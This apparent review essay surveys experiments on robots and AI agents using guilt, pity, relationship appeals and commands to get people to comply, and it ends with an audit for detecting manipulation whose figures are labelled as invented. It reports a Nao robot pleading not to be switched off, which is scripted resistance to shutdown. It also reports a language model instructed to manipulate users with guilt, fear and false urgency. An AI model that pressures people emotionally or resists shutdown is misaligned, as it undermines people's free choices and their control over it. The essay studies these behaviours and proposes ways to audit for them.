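A robot can make refusal feel bad without ordering or threatening anyone. A care robot trying to get a patient out of his chair for a walk could say, "You promised your daughter you would walk every day," "I'm afraid they will switch me off if you don't walk," or "It would make me happy if you walked."

These remarks depend on different feelings, though people might call them all guilt trips. The one about the promise works through guilt, the patient's discomfort at his own conduct. The one about being switched off works through pity for the robot. The one about happiness works through concern for a relationship, his wish to please the robot or stay on good terms with it. A frightened robot's plea still counts as a guilt appeal, even if it works entirely through pity, because it implies that refusing would hurt the robot.

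### Guilt appeals between people

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *When guilt works*, combined 26 studies in which 7,512 people received either a guilt appeal or a neutral message. On average, guilt appeals worked slightly better, by 0.19 standard deviations across all outcomes and 0.16 for behaviour. If half of the people who got a neutral message complied, an effect of 0.16 would mean that about 56 per cent of those who got a guilt appeal did.

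The results varied a great deal around this average. Peng and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.24, a standard deviation of about 0.49. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly a third are below zero, meaning that the guilt appeal does worse than a neutral message.

Guilt appeals seem to persuade less when they blame the listener. Appeals that only described someone's suffering had an average effect of 0.36, compared with 0.08 for those that also held the listener responsible. After the researchers adjusted for other features of the messages, the difference was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. In Washington State University's *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility*, Peng suggests letting people take responsibility themselves instead of telling them they are to blame. Appeals also did better when they offered a way to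 put things right. In health, where designers might most want a robot to use guilt, the average effect was about zero, but that figure comes from only two studies, and an earlier meta-analysis of health messages found a moderate effect.

People who have done something wrong are easier to influence. Peng and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses that found correlations of .28 and .26 between having wronged someone and complying with a later request. Both are larger than an effect of 0.19 standard deviations, which is equivalent to a correlation of about .09. A robot that uses guilt on someone who has done nothing wrong will probably have the weaker effect.

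Guilt can also make people angry. In one experiment, 240 American high school students read messages urging them to take school seriously, with low, moderate or high levels of guilt. Guilt directly increased their anger. It also led to negative thoughts about the message, but only by making students aware that the message was using guilt to persuade them. The guiltier they felt, the less positive they were about taking school seriously. These results are consistent with the idea that pressure makes people resist, and they mean that an appeal can make people feel guilty without persuading them.

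### Whether people feel guilty towards a machine

A robot that says "you are hurting me" can make listeners feel guilty only if they think a machine can be wronged. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) titled their paper *People Dont Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*, but later work suggests that this depends on the country.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan play one of two games for small sums of money, with either a human or an AI agent as partner. They compared the results with those of 604 people in the United States from an earlier study. In one game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player could then give both players 70 points or exploit the first player's trust by taking 100 and leaving them with nothing.

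Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while people in Japan cooperated equally with both. Americans felt bad about exploiting a human but not a machine, while people in Japan felt much the same about exploiting either. According to *Philosophy*, a news item from LMU, the Munich university where Karpus works, the researchers think guilt explains the difference in cooperation. This is plausible, but players may also have decided to take the money first and then told themselves that a machine can't mind.

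These AI agents had no bodies and never complained, so a robot that looks hurt might get a different response from Americans. Some participants in the Manitoba obedience experiment looked guilty when they let down a small humanoid robot. A robot can also appeal to guilt without being the victim. The patient reminded of his promise to his daughter may feel guilty towards her whether or not he thinks the robot has feelings.

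### Guilt trips in a negotiation

Stoll and colleagues (2016), in *Why Aren't You a Sassy Little Thing*, tested guilt in a negotiation, where people lost something by giving in. The robot either used guilt trips or did not, and it bargained either for itself or for someone else. Neither the guilt trips nor whom the robot represented significantly affected how much people conceded. Stoll's master's thesis reports the same result and describes the setting as competitive, unlike the helpful roles in which researchers usually study robots.

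Guilt trips gained the robot nothing and made it less credible, at least when it was bargaining for someone else. People found the robot most credible when it represented someone else and used no guilt trips. They found it less credible when it used guilt trips or bargained for itself. Perhaps people expect an agent to argue its client's case and see an emotional complaint from it as a trick. A robot bargaining for itself may already seem so odd that a guilt trip does little more to reduce its credibility.

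This is the only one of these robot experiments that tested guilt in a clear conflict of interest, and nobody appears to have repeated it. People are also on their guard in a negotiation, so a patient might react quite differently to the same words from a robot that has looked after him for months.

### A health warning at a vending machine

Kharub and colleagues (2022) tested a gentler appeal in *The Effectiveness of Robot-Enacted Messages to Reduce the Consumption of High-Sugar Energy Drinks*. They asked 206 students in Sydney to imagine choosing between two invented energy drinks, one with more sugar and one with more caffeine. Nao, the small humanoid from the Manitoba experiment, then suggested switching to the other drink, using a message based on guilt, humour or plain facts.

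About a quarter of those who heard the guilt message switched, more than in the other groups. The researchers write in their abstract that guilt messages were more likely to change people's choices, but they found no significant difference between the three messages (p = .576). Chance alone would produce gaps this large more than half the time. With about 69 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of 10 or even 15 percentage points, so it leaves open whether guilt works better than the other messages.

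Humour's advantage was clearer in the ratings. On a 7-point scale where higher scores meant less manipulative, the guilt message scored 4.67 and the joke 5.05. Willingness to buy the product averaged 3.72 after the guilt message and 4.48 after the joke. A shop would count lower willingness to buy as a failure, but a health campaign might not, since a warning about energy drinks is supposed to put people off them.

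It is doubtful whether the message used guilt at all. Students who chose the sugary drink heard that studies link high sugar intake to type 2 diabetes and weight gain, which most people would call a health warning. In a trial with 35 other students, the guilt message scored 4.06 out of 7 for evoking guilt, barely above the middle of the scale. The participants had to write a report for their course on which appeal the robot had used and whether it worked, so they had more reason than most customers to look for manipulation.

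Kharub and colleagues suggest that Nao conveyed guilt badly because its face and voice are limited, although it could giggle and put its hand over its mouth for the joke. This may be part of the reason, but Nao robots have persuaded people not to switch them off.

A reproach may be more acceptable when someone's behaviour affects other people. In a 2025 video experiment, 98 Americans watched a lifelike android called ERICA deal with someone who had ignored a polite reminder. It responded politely, with reasons, with displeasure or with anger. Viewers favoured anger most when the person was breaking COVID-19 rules and displeasure when the person was smoking where it was prohibited. They had no clear preference when the person had broken a diet, which the researchers suggest is because breaking a diet mainly affects the dieter. However, the viewers were judging how a robot should treat somebody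 else, and people may be more willing to see a smoker scolded than to be scolded themselves. Displeasure and anger also differ from guilt, though both imply that the person has done wrong.

### Begging not to be switched off

The best evidence for pleading comes from *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018). In the experiment, 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with the robot Nao, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot chatted and told jokes with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others. The experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked.

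For about half of the participants, the robot objected. It said, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and that it was afraid of staying in the dark for good. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this difference is about 13 to 42 percentage points, so the plea clearly had an effect, though 30 of the 43 still switched the robot off. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one.

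How long people hesitate after a robot pleads is a poor measure of how much they pity it. They waited 14.4 seconds after the plea if the robot had kept to the task but only 6.2 if it had been chatty, although they liked the chatty robot better. The researchers think that an outburst from a robot that had shown no feelings puzzled people, who needed time to make sense of it. People who were keen on technology also waited longer when the robot pleaded, perhaps because they wanted to see what it would do next. Those with very negative attitudes towards robots waited about as long whether it pleaded or not.

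The reasons people gave for leaving the robot on are better evidence. Of the 14 who left it on, including one whose robot had said nothing, eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Other reasons were that they had a free choice, hoped to continue the conversation or were afraid of doing something wrong. One man wrote that he had enjoyed the robot's company and would have felt guilty about doing something to it against its will. His answer combines guilt about his own conduct with something like concern for a relationship, so the two feelings can occur together.

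A robot's plea to be left on is easier to grant when people lose nothing by granting it and haven't been told to switch the robot off. *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) tested a harder case. The researchers told 106 students in Hungary beforehand to switch off a Nao robot after a task in which most of them guided it across a table of picture tiles. When a student was about to switch it off, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." The researchers recorded 35 students (33 per cent) as leaving it on.

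That is close to the 30 per cent in the earlier experiment, but the count included students who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do. Every student heard the plea, so nobody knows how many would have left a silent robot on. Students who reported more tension were more likely to leave the robot on, but this is limited evidence that discomfort makes people comply, because the researchers built part of the relationship into their measures. One of the tension questions asked how unsure students had been about switching the robot off, and the researchers counted undecided students as leaving it on.

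Őrsi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Spatola (2019), in which people who believed that mind and body are separate were more likely to turn a robot off despite its protest. This is possibly because they thought a machine could not have a mind, and so did not pity it.

People may feel something for a robot even when it doesn't plead. *It was Tragic* (2025) reports that participants interpreted a robot's standard shutdown in dramatically negative terms. In an experiment by Bartneck and colleagues (2007), switching off a robot supposedly erased its memories and personality. People hesitated about three times as long if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable during a game, but all of them switched it off. When Horstmann and colleagues' robot stayed silent, 41 out of 42 people switched it off. Sympathy alone seldom stopped people from turning a robot off, so the plea itself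 must matter.

Neither plea experiment included a robot that calmly asked to stay on, so we can't tell whether the expression of fear is what persuaded people. A robot that said "Please leave me on, I'm still saving your data" might have persuaded as many people, or more, without claiming to be afraid. Comparing a plea with silence shows only that pleading works better than saying nothing. Neither experiment established whether the plea made people trust the robot less.

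### Appeals to a relationship

People often appeal to a relationship when they want someone to be healthier, for example by telling a partner, "I'd be happier if you ate healthier." Some of these appeals are closer to threats, such as "I'm not sure I can stay with you if you keep smoking." In research on couples and families, both kinds of message have worked better than health facts.

Xu, van der Horst and colleagues (2025), in *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior*, tested only the gentler kind of appeal. In the study, 135 people sat on a sofa and played a guessing game for about ten minutes with Misty, a 36-centimetre robot with large eyes and a childlike voice. The robot then announced a five-minute break. It told one group that it cared about their health and that "it would make me happy if you could stand up and walk around." It told the other group that research shows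 active breaks improve physical health. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot and recorded what people did.

Participants were on their feet for an average of 207 seconds after the relationship appeal and 164 seconds after the health reasons, out of a possible 307. The difference was 43 seconds (95 per cent confidence interval about 6 to 80). About 37 per cent stayed active for the whole break after the relationship appeal, compared with 18 per cent after the health reasons. Nearly everyone stood up in both groups (94 and 90 per cent), so the appeal affected how long people complied much more than whether they did.

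People did not seem to resent the relationship appeal. On a 7-point scale, the perceived threat to their freedom averaged 2.56 for this appeal and 2.43 for the health reasons, and they found both about equally appropriate. This is the best support from a physical robot for the view that emotional pressure works because people don't resist it. Like the curiosity hook in the chatbot experiment, the appeal was very mild. The robot said it would be happy if people moved, but not that they would be wronging it if they stayed on the sofa.

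If the appeal worked through concern for a relationship, it should have worked best on people who felt attached to the robot. The opposite happened. Xu and colleagues fitted a model in which the extra time that the relationship appeal produced, compared with health reasons, was

205 − 36.3 × attachment seconds,

with attachment measured from 1 to 7. For someone who scored 2, the appeal added about 132 seconds. For someone who scored 4, it added 60, and at about 5.6 the advantage disappeared. Attached people stayed active for longer when they heard the health reasons, but attachment made little difference to those who heard the relationship appeal.

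The researchers suspect that a five-minute break was too short to show the full effect of attachment. They may be right, since over a third of people who heard the relationship appeal were already active for the whole break. But people may also have complied out of ordinary politeness, without feeling any attachment. The robot's childlike looks may have made them want to please it. And the health reasons may have had little effect because most people already know that walking is good for them. A neutral request to stand up would have helped separate these explanations.

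An earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues had the opposite result. People who watched videos of a robot reported weaker intentions to become more active after relationship appeals than after health reasons. The viewers also considered the relationship appeals less appropriate and felt more reactance. Xu and colleagues point out that these viewers had not met the robot, had only imagined that they had been sitting, and could compare several messages side by side.

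The wording may matter as well. One line in the videos was "I will like you more if you can be more physically active", which makes the robot's affection depend on obedience. A robot that says it would be happy sets no such condition. That kind of line beat logical arguments in Saunderson and Nejat's second jelly-bean game, so two experiments with physical robots support it. Only Xu and colleagues' experiment tested it on a health habit, and that experiment measured a single break.

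### Whether the results conflict

Emotional appeals from robots fail in a negotiation, make no clear difference at a vending machine, stop people from switching a robot off and keep people standing. Most of the apparent contradiction between these results comes from treating every appeal as guilt, when the appeals involve different feelings.

| Appeal | Feeling it mainly targets | Effect on compliance | Compared with | Cost of complying | Support |
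|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt trips in a negotiation | Guilt | No significant difference | No guilt trips | A worse deal | One experiment |
| Warning about an energy drink | Guilt, though weakly | No significant difference | Jokes and facts | Changing an imaginary choice | One experiment |
| "Please do not switch me off!" | Pity | 30% left the robot on, compared with 2% | Silence | Nothing | Two experiments, only one with a silent robot |
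| "It would make me happy" if you moved | Concern for a relationship | Similar numbers stood up, but stayed active 43 seconds longer | Health reasons | A short walk during a break | One experiment with a physical robot; a video study found the opposite |

The pattern resembles the research on people, in which describing suffering worked better than blaming the listener. It also fits the idea that a humble plea suits a robot that people see as a servant, while a reproach does not. But a humble plea can damage a robot's image, since people had little trust in the "poor cleaner" at the station.

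It is too early to conclude that pity moves people and guilt doesn't, because the experiments also differed in what each appeal was compared with and what complying required. The plea was compared with silence, and people could comply without giving anything up. Guilt was compared with other ways of talking, and in the negotiation people had to give something up. If Horstmann and colleagues had paid participants a few euros to switch the robot off, perhaps hardly anyone would have left it on. Guilt might have won some concessions from Stoll and colleagues' participants if they had lost nothing by conceding.

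Xu and colleagues' two experiments both compared relationship appeals with health reasons, but got opposite results. The live experiment is better evidence of what people do, but it doesn't show that viewers in the other experiment were wrong about how they would feel if they heard such appeals every day.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by having a robot ask people to do something inconvenient, such as staying ten minutes after a session to sort its cards. The robot would ask one group neutrally, give another a reason, remind a third that they had agreed to help, tell a fourth that it was afraid of failing, and tell a fifth that it would be happy if they stayed. Participants would then rate their guilt, pity, anger, trust in the robot and wish to please it. If the reminder made people feel guilty but no more of them stayed, guilt would have failed to persuade them. If the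 reminder didn't make them feel guilty, the experiment would reveal little about whether guilt persuades.

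## Whether the robot's standing, the order of its requests and repeated meetings change the result

Most experiments on robots' requests give the robot one role and let people meet it only once, so they can't show whether a tactic such as a command backfires in every situation or only in some. If the command itself is the problem, it should do worse than a polite request from any robot, however often people have met it. If the situation matters more, the gap should shrink or reverse when the robot has higher standing (the authority or rank people grant it) or when people have got used to it.

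A few experiments have varied the robot's role, the order of its requests or the number of meetings. Those that tested pressure used commands, so the experiments provide little evidence about guilt or threats.

### Pepper as experimenter and as helper

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, tested the robot Pepper in two roles. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, they randomly assigned half of the 32 participants, aged 18 to 41, to each role. For one half, Pepper was the experimenter. It called "please come in" when they knocked and invited them to sit down, while Saunderson watched through a camera. Most of them looked uncomfortable for the first 30 seconds to two minutes. For the other half, Saunderson was the experimenter and introduced Pepper as a helper.

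The participants did attention and memory tasks, such as recalling a sequence of items, which were hard enough that they might want a hint. They answered, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured how much the suggestion changed their answers. According to Popular Science, Pepper was about 60 per cent persuasive as a helper, with both men and women. As the experimenter, it was about 45 per cent persuasive with women and 25 per cent with men.

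The researchers had expected the opposite, because authority usually makes people more persuasive. Their main explanation is that an authority needs legitimacy. People must feel they have something in common with whoever is in charge and trust them to reach a shared goal, and few participants had any history with a social robot. They also suggest that the robot in charge seemed dominant or threatened people's autonomy, perhaps especially men's. But the difference between men and women may be chance. If each group was half men, the figures of 25 and 45 per cent each come from about eight people.

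People may also have doubted Pepper's advice for reasons other than dislike of a robot in charge. Saunderson in effect vouched for Pepper when he introduced it as a helper, but when Pepper ran the test itself, people may have wondered why an examiner would give away the answers. Having a human experimenter make the same suggestions would have shown whether people distrust hints from any examiner.

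Everyone did the tasks twice, once with money for correct answers and once with penalties for wrong ones. Pepper was more persuasive when it offered rewards. The researchers explain this with prospect theory, which says that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and take risks when they stand to lose. If Pepper's suggestion felt safer than their own guess, people would follow it more readily for a reward. But U of T Engineering describes the rewards as coming first. If that was the order for everyone, people may have needed Pepper less in the penalty round because they already knew the tasks. The penalties were for wrong answers rather than for ignoring the robot, so they were not threats.

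Pepper only made suggestions in both roles, so the experiment shows that a robot's standing can change the effect of even a mild tactic. Pepper had less influence when it was in charge, but most people in that group were following its hints by the end.

### Robots with power over people

Hou, Lee and Jung (2023), in *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?*, concluded that robots in power can have more influence on decisions than humans, which seems to contradict Saunderson and Nejat's finding. The two findings can both be true because Saunderson and Nejat compared a robot in charge with the same robot as a helper, while Hou, Lee and Jung compared robots with humans. For example, a robot might persuade 60 per cent of people as a helper and 35 per cent as a boss, and still do better than a human boss who persuades 30 per cent.

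Power also differs from authority. According to *Power in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hou, Cheon and Jung, 2024), social psychologists now mostly define power as control over resources or outcomes that other people value, such as a bonus. Authority is power that people accept as rightful, and dominance is a controlling way of communicating. A robot that acts dominant often gains no influence. Saunderson and Nejat's experiment put Pepper in charge of the session but gave it no extra control over money, since it offered the same rewards and penalties in the helper role. A robot that decides what people earn might well have more influence than one that only runs the session.

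Robots can also have more influence than humans without having any power. In *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (2021), people made 66 estimates and could adjust each one after learning their partner's. They relied mainly on their own estimates, but gave a robot's more weight (0.35, where 0.5 means equal weight) than a computer's (0.26) or a human's (0.23). A robot boss might therefore have more influence than a human boss at such tasks because people expect robots to be good at estimating, not because they respect its position.

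Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested legitimacy more directly in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?* In three online experiments, 431 people made uncertain decisions about how to allocate resources. A human or a virtual robot led the team and controlled the final decision and the bonuses. In two of the experiments, the researchers varied whether the leader seemed to deserve the position, using information about its competence and the fairness of the procedure that had put it in charge. People complied more with a robot when its power seemed legitimate.

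In the third experiment, people judged the leader's legitimacy for themselves. They considered the robot a less legitimate leader than the human and complied with it less, and the difference in perceived legitimacy statistically accounted for the difference in compliance. This supports Saunderson and Nejat's explanation, though people may have called the robot illegitimate because they disagreed with its decisions. The result also means that a robot in power doesn't always have more influence than a human.

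In an experiment by Sembroski and colleagues, which Hou, Cheon and Jung describe, participants usually followed a human's instruction over a robot's. But they followed the robot if they saw it as a member of their own group and the human had little authority. This fits the idea that legitimacy depends partly on having something in common.

A robot doesn't seem to benefit from merely looking dominant. In *Robot in Charge*, Li, Ju and Nass showed people videos of a human and a robot together. Viewers trusted both partners more when the human was dominant than when the robot was. When both partners were human, it made no such difference which one was dominant. People therefore seem to object to dominance more in a robot than in a human, as the argument from the robot's low rank predicts.

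### Who takes the lift first

The food-delivery experiment by Babel and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a robot's standing changes the effect of its commands. The 335 participants imagined being in a hurry, with heavy shopping, in a tall building whose only lift had room for either them or a delivery robot. Those who let the robot go first had to wait in front of their screen for 30 seconds.

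The researchers told some participants that the robot would give priority to humans because its programming made it submissive. They told others that it would not always do so because its programming made it dominant. On average, participants put the chance that the robot would go first at 30 per cent after reading the submissive description and 75 per cent after reading the dominant one. The robot then asked politely or gave a command. Participants said whether they would let it go first, and only afterwards saw a video of what it did.

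| What people expected | What the robot then did | Would let it go first after a polite request | Would let it go first after a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would wait | Waited | 68% | 50% |
| It would wait | Went first | 62% | 56% |
| It would go first | Went first | 83% | 65% |

The researchers found no significant difference in compliance between the polite request and the command in any single row. But each group had fewer than 60 people, so these comparisons can easily miss a real difference, and compliance was higher with the polite request in all three rows. With the rows combined, 71 per cent would have complied with the polite request and 57 per cent with the command. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this gap is about 4 to 24 percentage points, so politeness probably did win more compliance, as well as more acceptance and trust.

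People's expectations mattered about as much as the robot's wording. Of the people who expected the robot to go first, 74 per cent would have let it, compared with 59 per cent of those who expected it to wait. The gap between wordings was also about 15 points, although the researchers concluded that expectations were more decisive.

The command did worse than the polite request whether people expected an assertive robot or a submissive one. It trailed by 18 points in the first group and 12 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Expecting an assertive robot made people readier to give way, but there is no sign that it made commanding a better choice than asking. In this experiment, the disadvantage seems to come from the command itself, although the overall level of compliance depended on the situation.

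The best result, 83 per cent, came from a polite robot that people expected to be assertive. This was significantly higher than three of the other five results, but the differences from the other two, 68 and 65 per cent, could be due to chance. Babel and colleagues take this as a sign that service robots would work better if people stopped seeing them as inferior, and ask whether robots that do human jobs should have certain rights to priority.

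People may instead have let the robot go first because they expected to lose the lift anyway. The description presented the robot as dominant but gave no reason why it deserved to go first. Steindl and colleagues report that people tend to accept a restriction that is certain to take effect. If that happened at the lift, people gave way to the robot without granting it any higher rank. Researchers could test this by telling some people that residents had agreed to let deliveries go first, but that the robot would wait if anyone objected.

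Asking politely also didn't make up for the robot jumping the queue. Some people chose to go first, expecting the robot to wait, but it took the lift anyway. Their reactance averaged 5.6 after a polite request and 5.5 after a command. Among people who had agreed to let the robot go first, it averaged 2.4 and 3.1, respectively. Those who refused may have disliked the robot to begin with, but it makes sense that asking politely doesn't help much if the robot ignores the answer.

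Afterwards, participants imagined a human delivery worker behaving in the same way. In three of the four groups that had expected the robot to wait, significantly more people would have given way to the human than to the robot. After a polite request, for example, 86 per cent would have given way to the human and 68 per cent to the robot. The researchers report no such difference in the groups that expected an assertive robot. The difference in the other groups fits the idea that people usually rank robots lower, though the comparison is difficult because participants saw the robot in a video but had to imagine the human.

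### Whether to start with an order

People often ask nicely first and become firmer if refused, as the experimenters did in the obedience studies. A virtual-reality experiment tested whether a household robot should do the same. Its 57 participants, mostly psychology students, sorted dishes onto a shelf in a simulated kitchen before a party. When they had nine items left, a humanoid robot came in, said it would like to continue cleaning there and made a request. If they were still in the way ten seconds later, it made a different request.

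The robot could ask politely, point out that moving would mean a clean kitchen, or give a command. The researchers combined these into six two-step sequences, such as a polite request followed by a command, or the reverse. A control group heard only the remark about cleaning. Everyone went through the scene twice, and the researchers recorded whether people actually stepped aside.

Overall, people complied between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, with no significant differences between the sequences. But the first time, people who heard a sequence that began with a command found the robot less acceptable, less polite and less trustworthy. The gap was large, at about one standard deviation for both acceptance and trust. The second time, none of these ratings differed significantly.

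The compliance result can rule out only very large differences between sequences, because each had only eight or nine participants. A comparison of two groups of eight would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if one sequence persuaded half the people and the other practically all of them. Even comparing the 16 people whose robot started with a command with the other 34, the difference would have to be about as large as 50 versus 88 per cent for the same chance of detection. The researchers note that when the robot asked politely and then commanded, compliance was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than in the control group in both rounds. But the control group had only seven members, so each person changed its compliance rate by 14 points.

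The harm from opening with a command also may not have faded. The researchers tested each round separately, and a gap that is significant in one round but not in the next hasn't necessarily shrunk. Only people who refused the first request could hear and rate a whole sequence, so the groups behind these comparisons were even smaller, and their members could change between rounds. But people did seem to get used to the robot. They found its requests less intense the second time, and 48 per cent said they had hesitated in the first round but not in the second.

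In interviews, only 6 per cent of participants said the way the robot asked was the reason for their decision. More mentioned the benefits or costs of moving, or whose task came first, and 61 per cent considered their own task more important than the robot's. These answers suggest that the situation mattered more than the tactic, though people may not notice how much wording affects them.

Two participants described opposite reactions to a command. One had been about to step aside when the robot's unfriendly order put her off, and she moved only after it asked more nicely. The other moved because the robot seemed determined and she thought it would keep bothering her. If pressure makes some people resist and others give in, a group average could hide both effects.

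### Thanks that come after the favour

A household robot makes similar requests repeatedly, so their effect on the first day may not last. In an online study with 103 people, a household robot made requests in six trials over two sessions. It used a polite appeal, a command, or a request phrased to sound small. It also thanked some participants when they complied.

Making the request sound small and then thanking people was the most effective combination, and people's trust in it rose significantly over time. It was also the only tactic for which people said they would comply with the robot about as often as with a member of their household. This is encouraging for designers who want robots to be both effective and polite, because in the lift experiment people favoured the human in most of the groups that expected a submissive robot.

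The timing of the thanks probably mattered. In Babel and colleagues' earlier kitchen scene, thanking people in advance worked badly. Thanking someone after they have moved puts no pressure on the decision to move, though it may make the next request easier to grant.

But the robot thanked only people who complied, so their trust may have grown because it was polite to them. If each participant met only one of the six combinations, about 17 people tried each. The best of six small groups will usually look better than it really is, so the result needs to be replicated. The participants also reported what they would do in imagined scenes, where they didn't actually have to stay out of the kitchen for an extra minute.

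A robot can honestly present a request as small only if it is small. If it promises to be quick and then takes 20 minutes to clean the floor, people will notice, and after a few such evenings the promise might lower both compliance and trust. The study gives no reason to think that playing down a large request would work for long.

### What happens over months

Even a small loss of goodwill matters when a robot makes many requests. Take again the invented example of 100 travellers, 60 of whom comply with every neutral request and 70 with a first guilt appeal. If *x* of them comply with the guilt appeal at every later meeting, it has done at least as well overall after *n* meetings only if

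*x* ≥ 60 − 10/(*n* − 1).

With six meetings, later compliance must stay at 58 or above, and with 30, at almost 60. The ten extra people who comply at the first meeting make less difference as the number of meetings grows, so a tactic that slightly annoys people could look successful in a laboratory but fail within a month at home.

People may also change their behaviour as they learn how a robot behaves. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that merges aggressively, which may make a human driver more defensive and gain the car some space. As such cars become common, however, people form new expectations about how closely they can follow them, and they leave more of the responsibility for avoiding incidents to the cars. A driver who learns that the car will always brake has less reason to give way.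 Similarly, if a robot vacuum cleaner threatens to stop working but cleans as usual the next morning, people will soon stop believing the threat.

Habituation could also help a pushy robot if people stop resenting its commands, but they might stop listening instead. Neither the two rounds in the virtual kitchen nor the six trials over two sessions can show which happens. These experiments also don't show whether thanks start to sound mechanical with repetition, whether guilt becomes more effective as people grow attached to a robot, or how often owners switch a demanding robot off for good.

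To find out, researchers could put the same model of robot in a few hundred homes for six months and randomly assign each household one way of asking. The robot could record whether people complied with each request and when they switched it off, and the owners could rate their trust in it every month. The tactic would need to stay the same throughout, because people who have already heard a robot give orders may not trust its politeness.

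## Detecting and limiting manipulation by robots and other artificial agents

Complaints are probably the first thing a company would check to find out whether its robot manipulates people, but they miss any tactic that works without annoying people, as the promise of "one more thing" did in the companion-app experiment. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots*, where a Pepper robot made up its own arguments, one participant said afterwards that the robot hadn't been persuasive at all, although she had followed all three of its suggestions. She may simply have agreed with them, but even if the robot had manipulated her, she would not have complained.

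### What an audit should record

Pressure tends to appear when somebody says no or tries to leave, so testers have to refuse requests and say goodbye many times, in different words. They should record the robot's movements as well as its words, since a robot can plead by looking frightened. They also need to know what the robot heard, because a robot that asks again after mishearing "no" has a different fault from one designed to insist, even if the two feel the same to the person refusing. Pepper's software made mistakes with 92 of the 234 things people said to it, and 26 of those mistakes affected the conversation.

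A transcript shows how often a robot uses a tactic, but not whether the tactic works. To find that out, testers must compare the tactic with a neutral reply that leaves the conversation just as open. They should also ask people how manipulative the robot seemed, and check weeks later whether those people still use it.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured the frequency and effect of manipulation separately, in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About two-thirds chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, which argued for one side of a policy debate, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. The rest read cards that favoured one side. The researchers gave the model the same hidden goal in all the chats, but told it to use manipulative cues such as guilt, fear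 and false urgency in half of them and not to deceive anyone in the other half.

In the policy debates, 30.3 per cent of replies contained a manipulative cue when the model was told to use such cues, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal. The two conditions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds or agreed to sign a petition. In the health task, however, the model told to manipulate won over more people who had started on the other side. More manipulation therefore sometimes means more influence, but counting cues is not a reliable way to measure that influence.

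Conversations that contained appeals to guilt or fear were less likely to end with the person taking the model's side. Guilt may have backfired, or the model may have used it when someone was already resisting. Only an experiment that assigns guilt appeals at random could distinguish between these explanations.

### An invented audit of a home robot

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company makes a home robot that cleans, plays games and sells a subscription for more games. Testers refuse its requests 200 times, 100 with a new robot and 100 with one that has spent a month in the household. Two coders independently read all the robots' replies and mark those that contain a pressure tactic.

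Both coders find pressure in 44 replies, neither finds it in 140, and they disagree about 16. They agree on 92 per cent of replies, but two people who usually answer "no pressure" will often agree by luck. The first coder marked 54 replies (27 per cent) and the second marked 50 (25 per cent), so luck alone would produce agreement on

0.27 × 0.25 + 0.73 × 0.75 = 0.615, or about 62 per cent of replies.

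Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(0.92 − 0.615)/(1 − 0.615) ≈ 0.79,

where 0 is no better than luck and 1 is perfect. That is good enough for a count, though the company should read the 16 disputed replies, which are probably lines such as "Oh, already?" The researchers who coded Pepper's conversations settled their differences by discussion instead. Discussion may improve the coding, but it gives no figure for how often independent coders would agree.

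A third person reads the disputed replies and counts eight of them as pressure. That brings the total to 52 pressure replies, or 26 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 20 to 32 per cent.

The company set its decision rule before anyone counted the tactics in the robot's replies. A single threat requires a repair and a new audit. Any other tactic that appears in at least 5 per cent of replies gets a second test, with 1,200 households that have just turned down the subscription. The robot answers a third of them neutrally, a third with a guilt appeal and a third by insisting. The company must remove a tactic if it does any of the following by a margin that chance would rarely produce: sells more subscriptions than the neutral reply, seems more manipulative or drives more people to stop using the robot. Extra sales count against a tactic because these people had already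 said no and the robot gave them no new reason to change their minds.

| Reply to a refusal | Found in 200 replies | Then subscribed | Perceived manipulation (1–7) | Still using the robot after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | not a pressure tactic | 30% | 3.1 | 88% |
| Guilt appeal | 24 | 42% | 3.3 | 87% |
| Insistence | 20 | 31% | 4.6 | 78% |
| Command | 6 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
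| Threat | 2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Insistence sold almost no extra subscriptions and drove away customers, who would probably have complained. Guilt appeals raised the subscription rate by 12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 5 to 19), and hardly anyone minded them. The rule removes both tactics, but customer complaints would never have alerted the company to the guilt appeals.

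The two threats show why 200 refusals may be too few. Even if the testers had heard no threats, the true rate could have been about 1.5 per cent, since a robot that threatens people at that rate has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 200 refusals without a threat. In 100,000 homes with one refusal each a day, that rate would produce 1,500 threats a day.

### Short studies of encouraging robots

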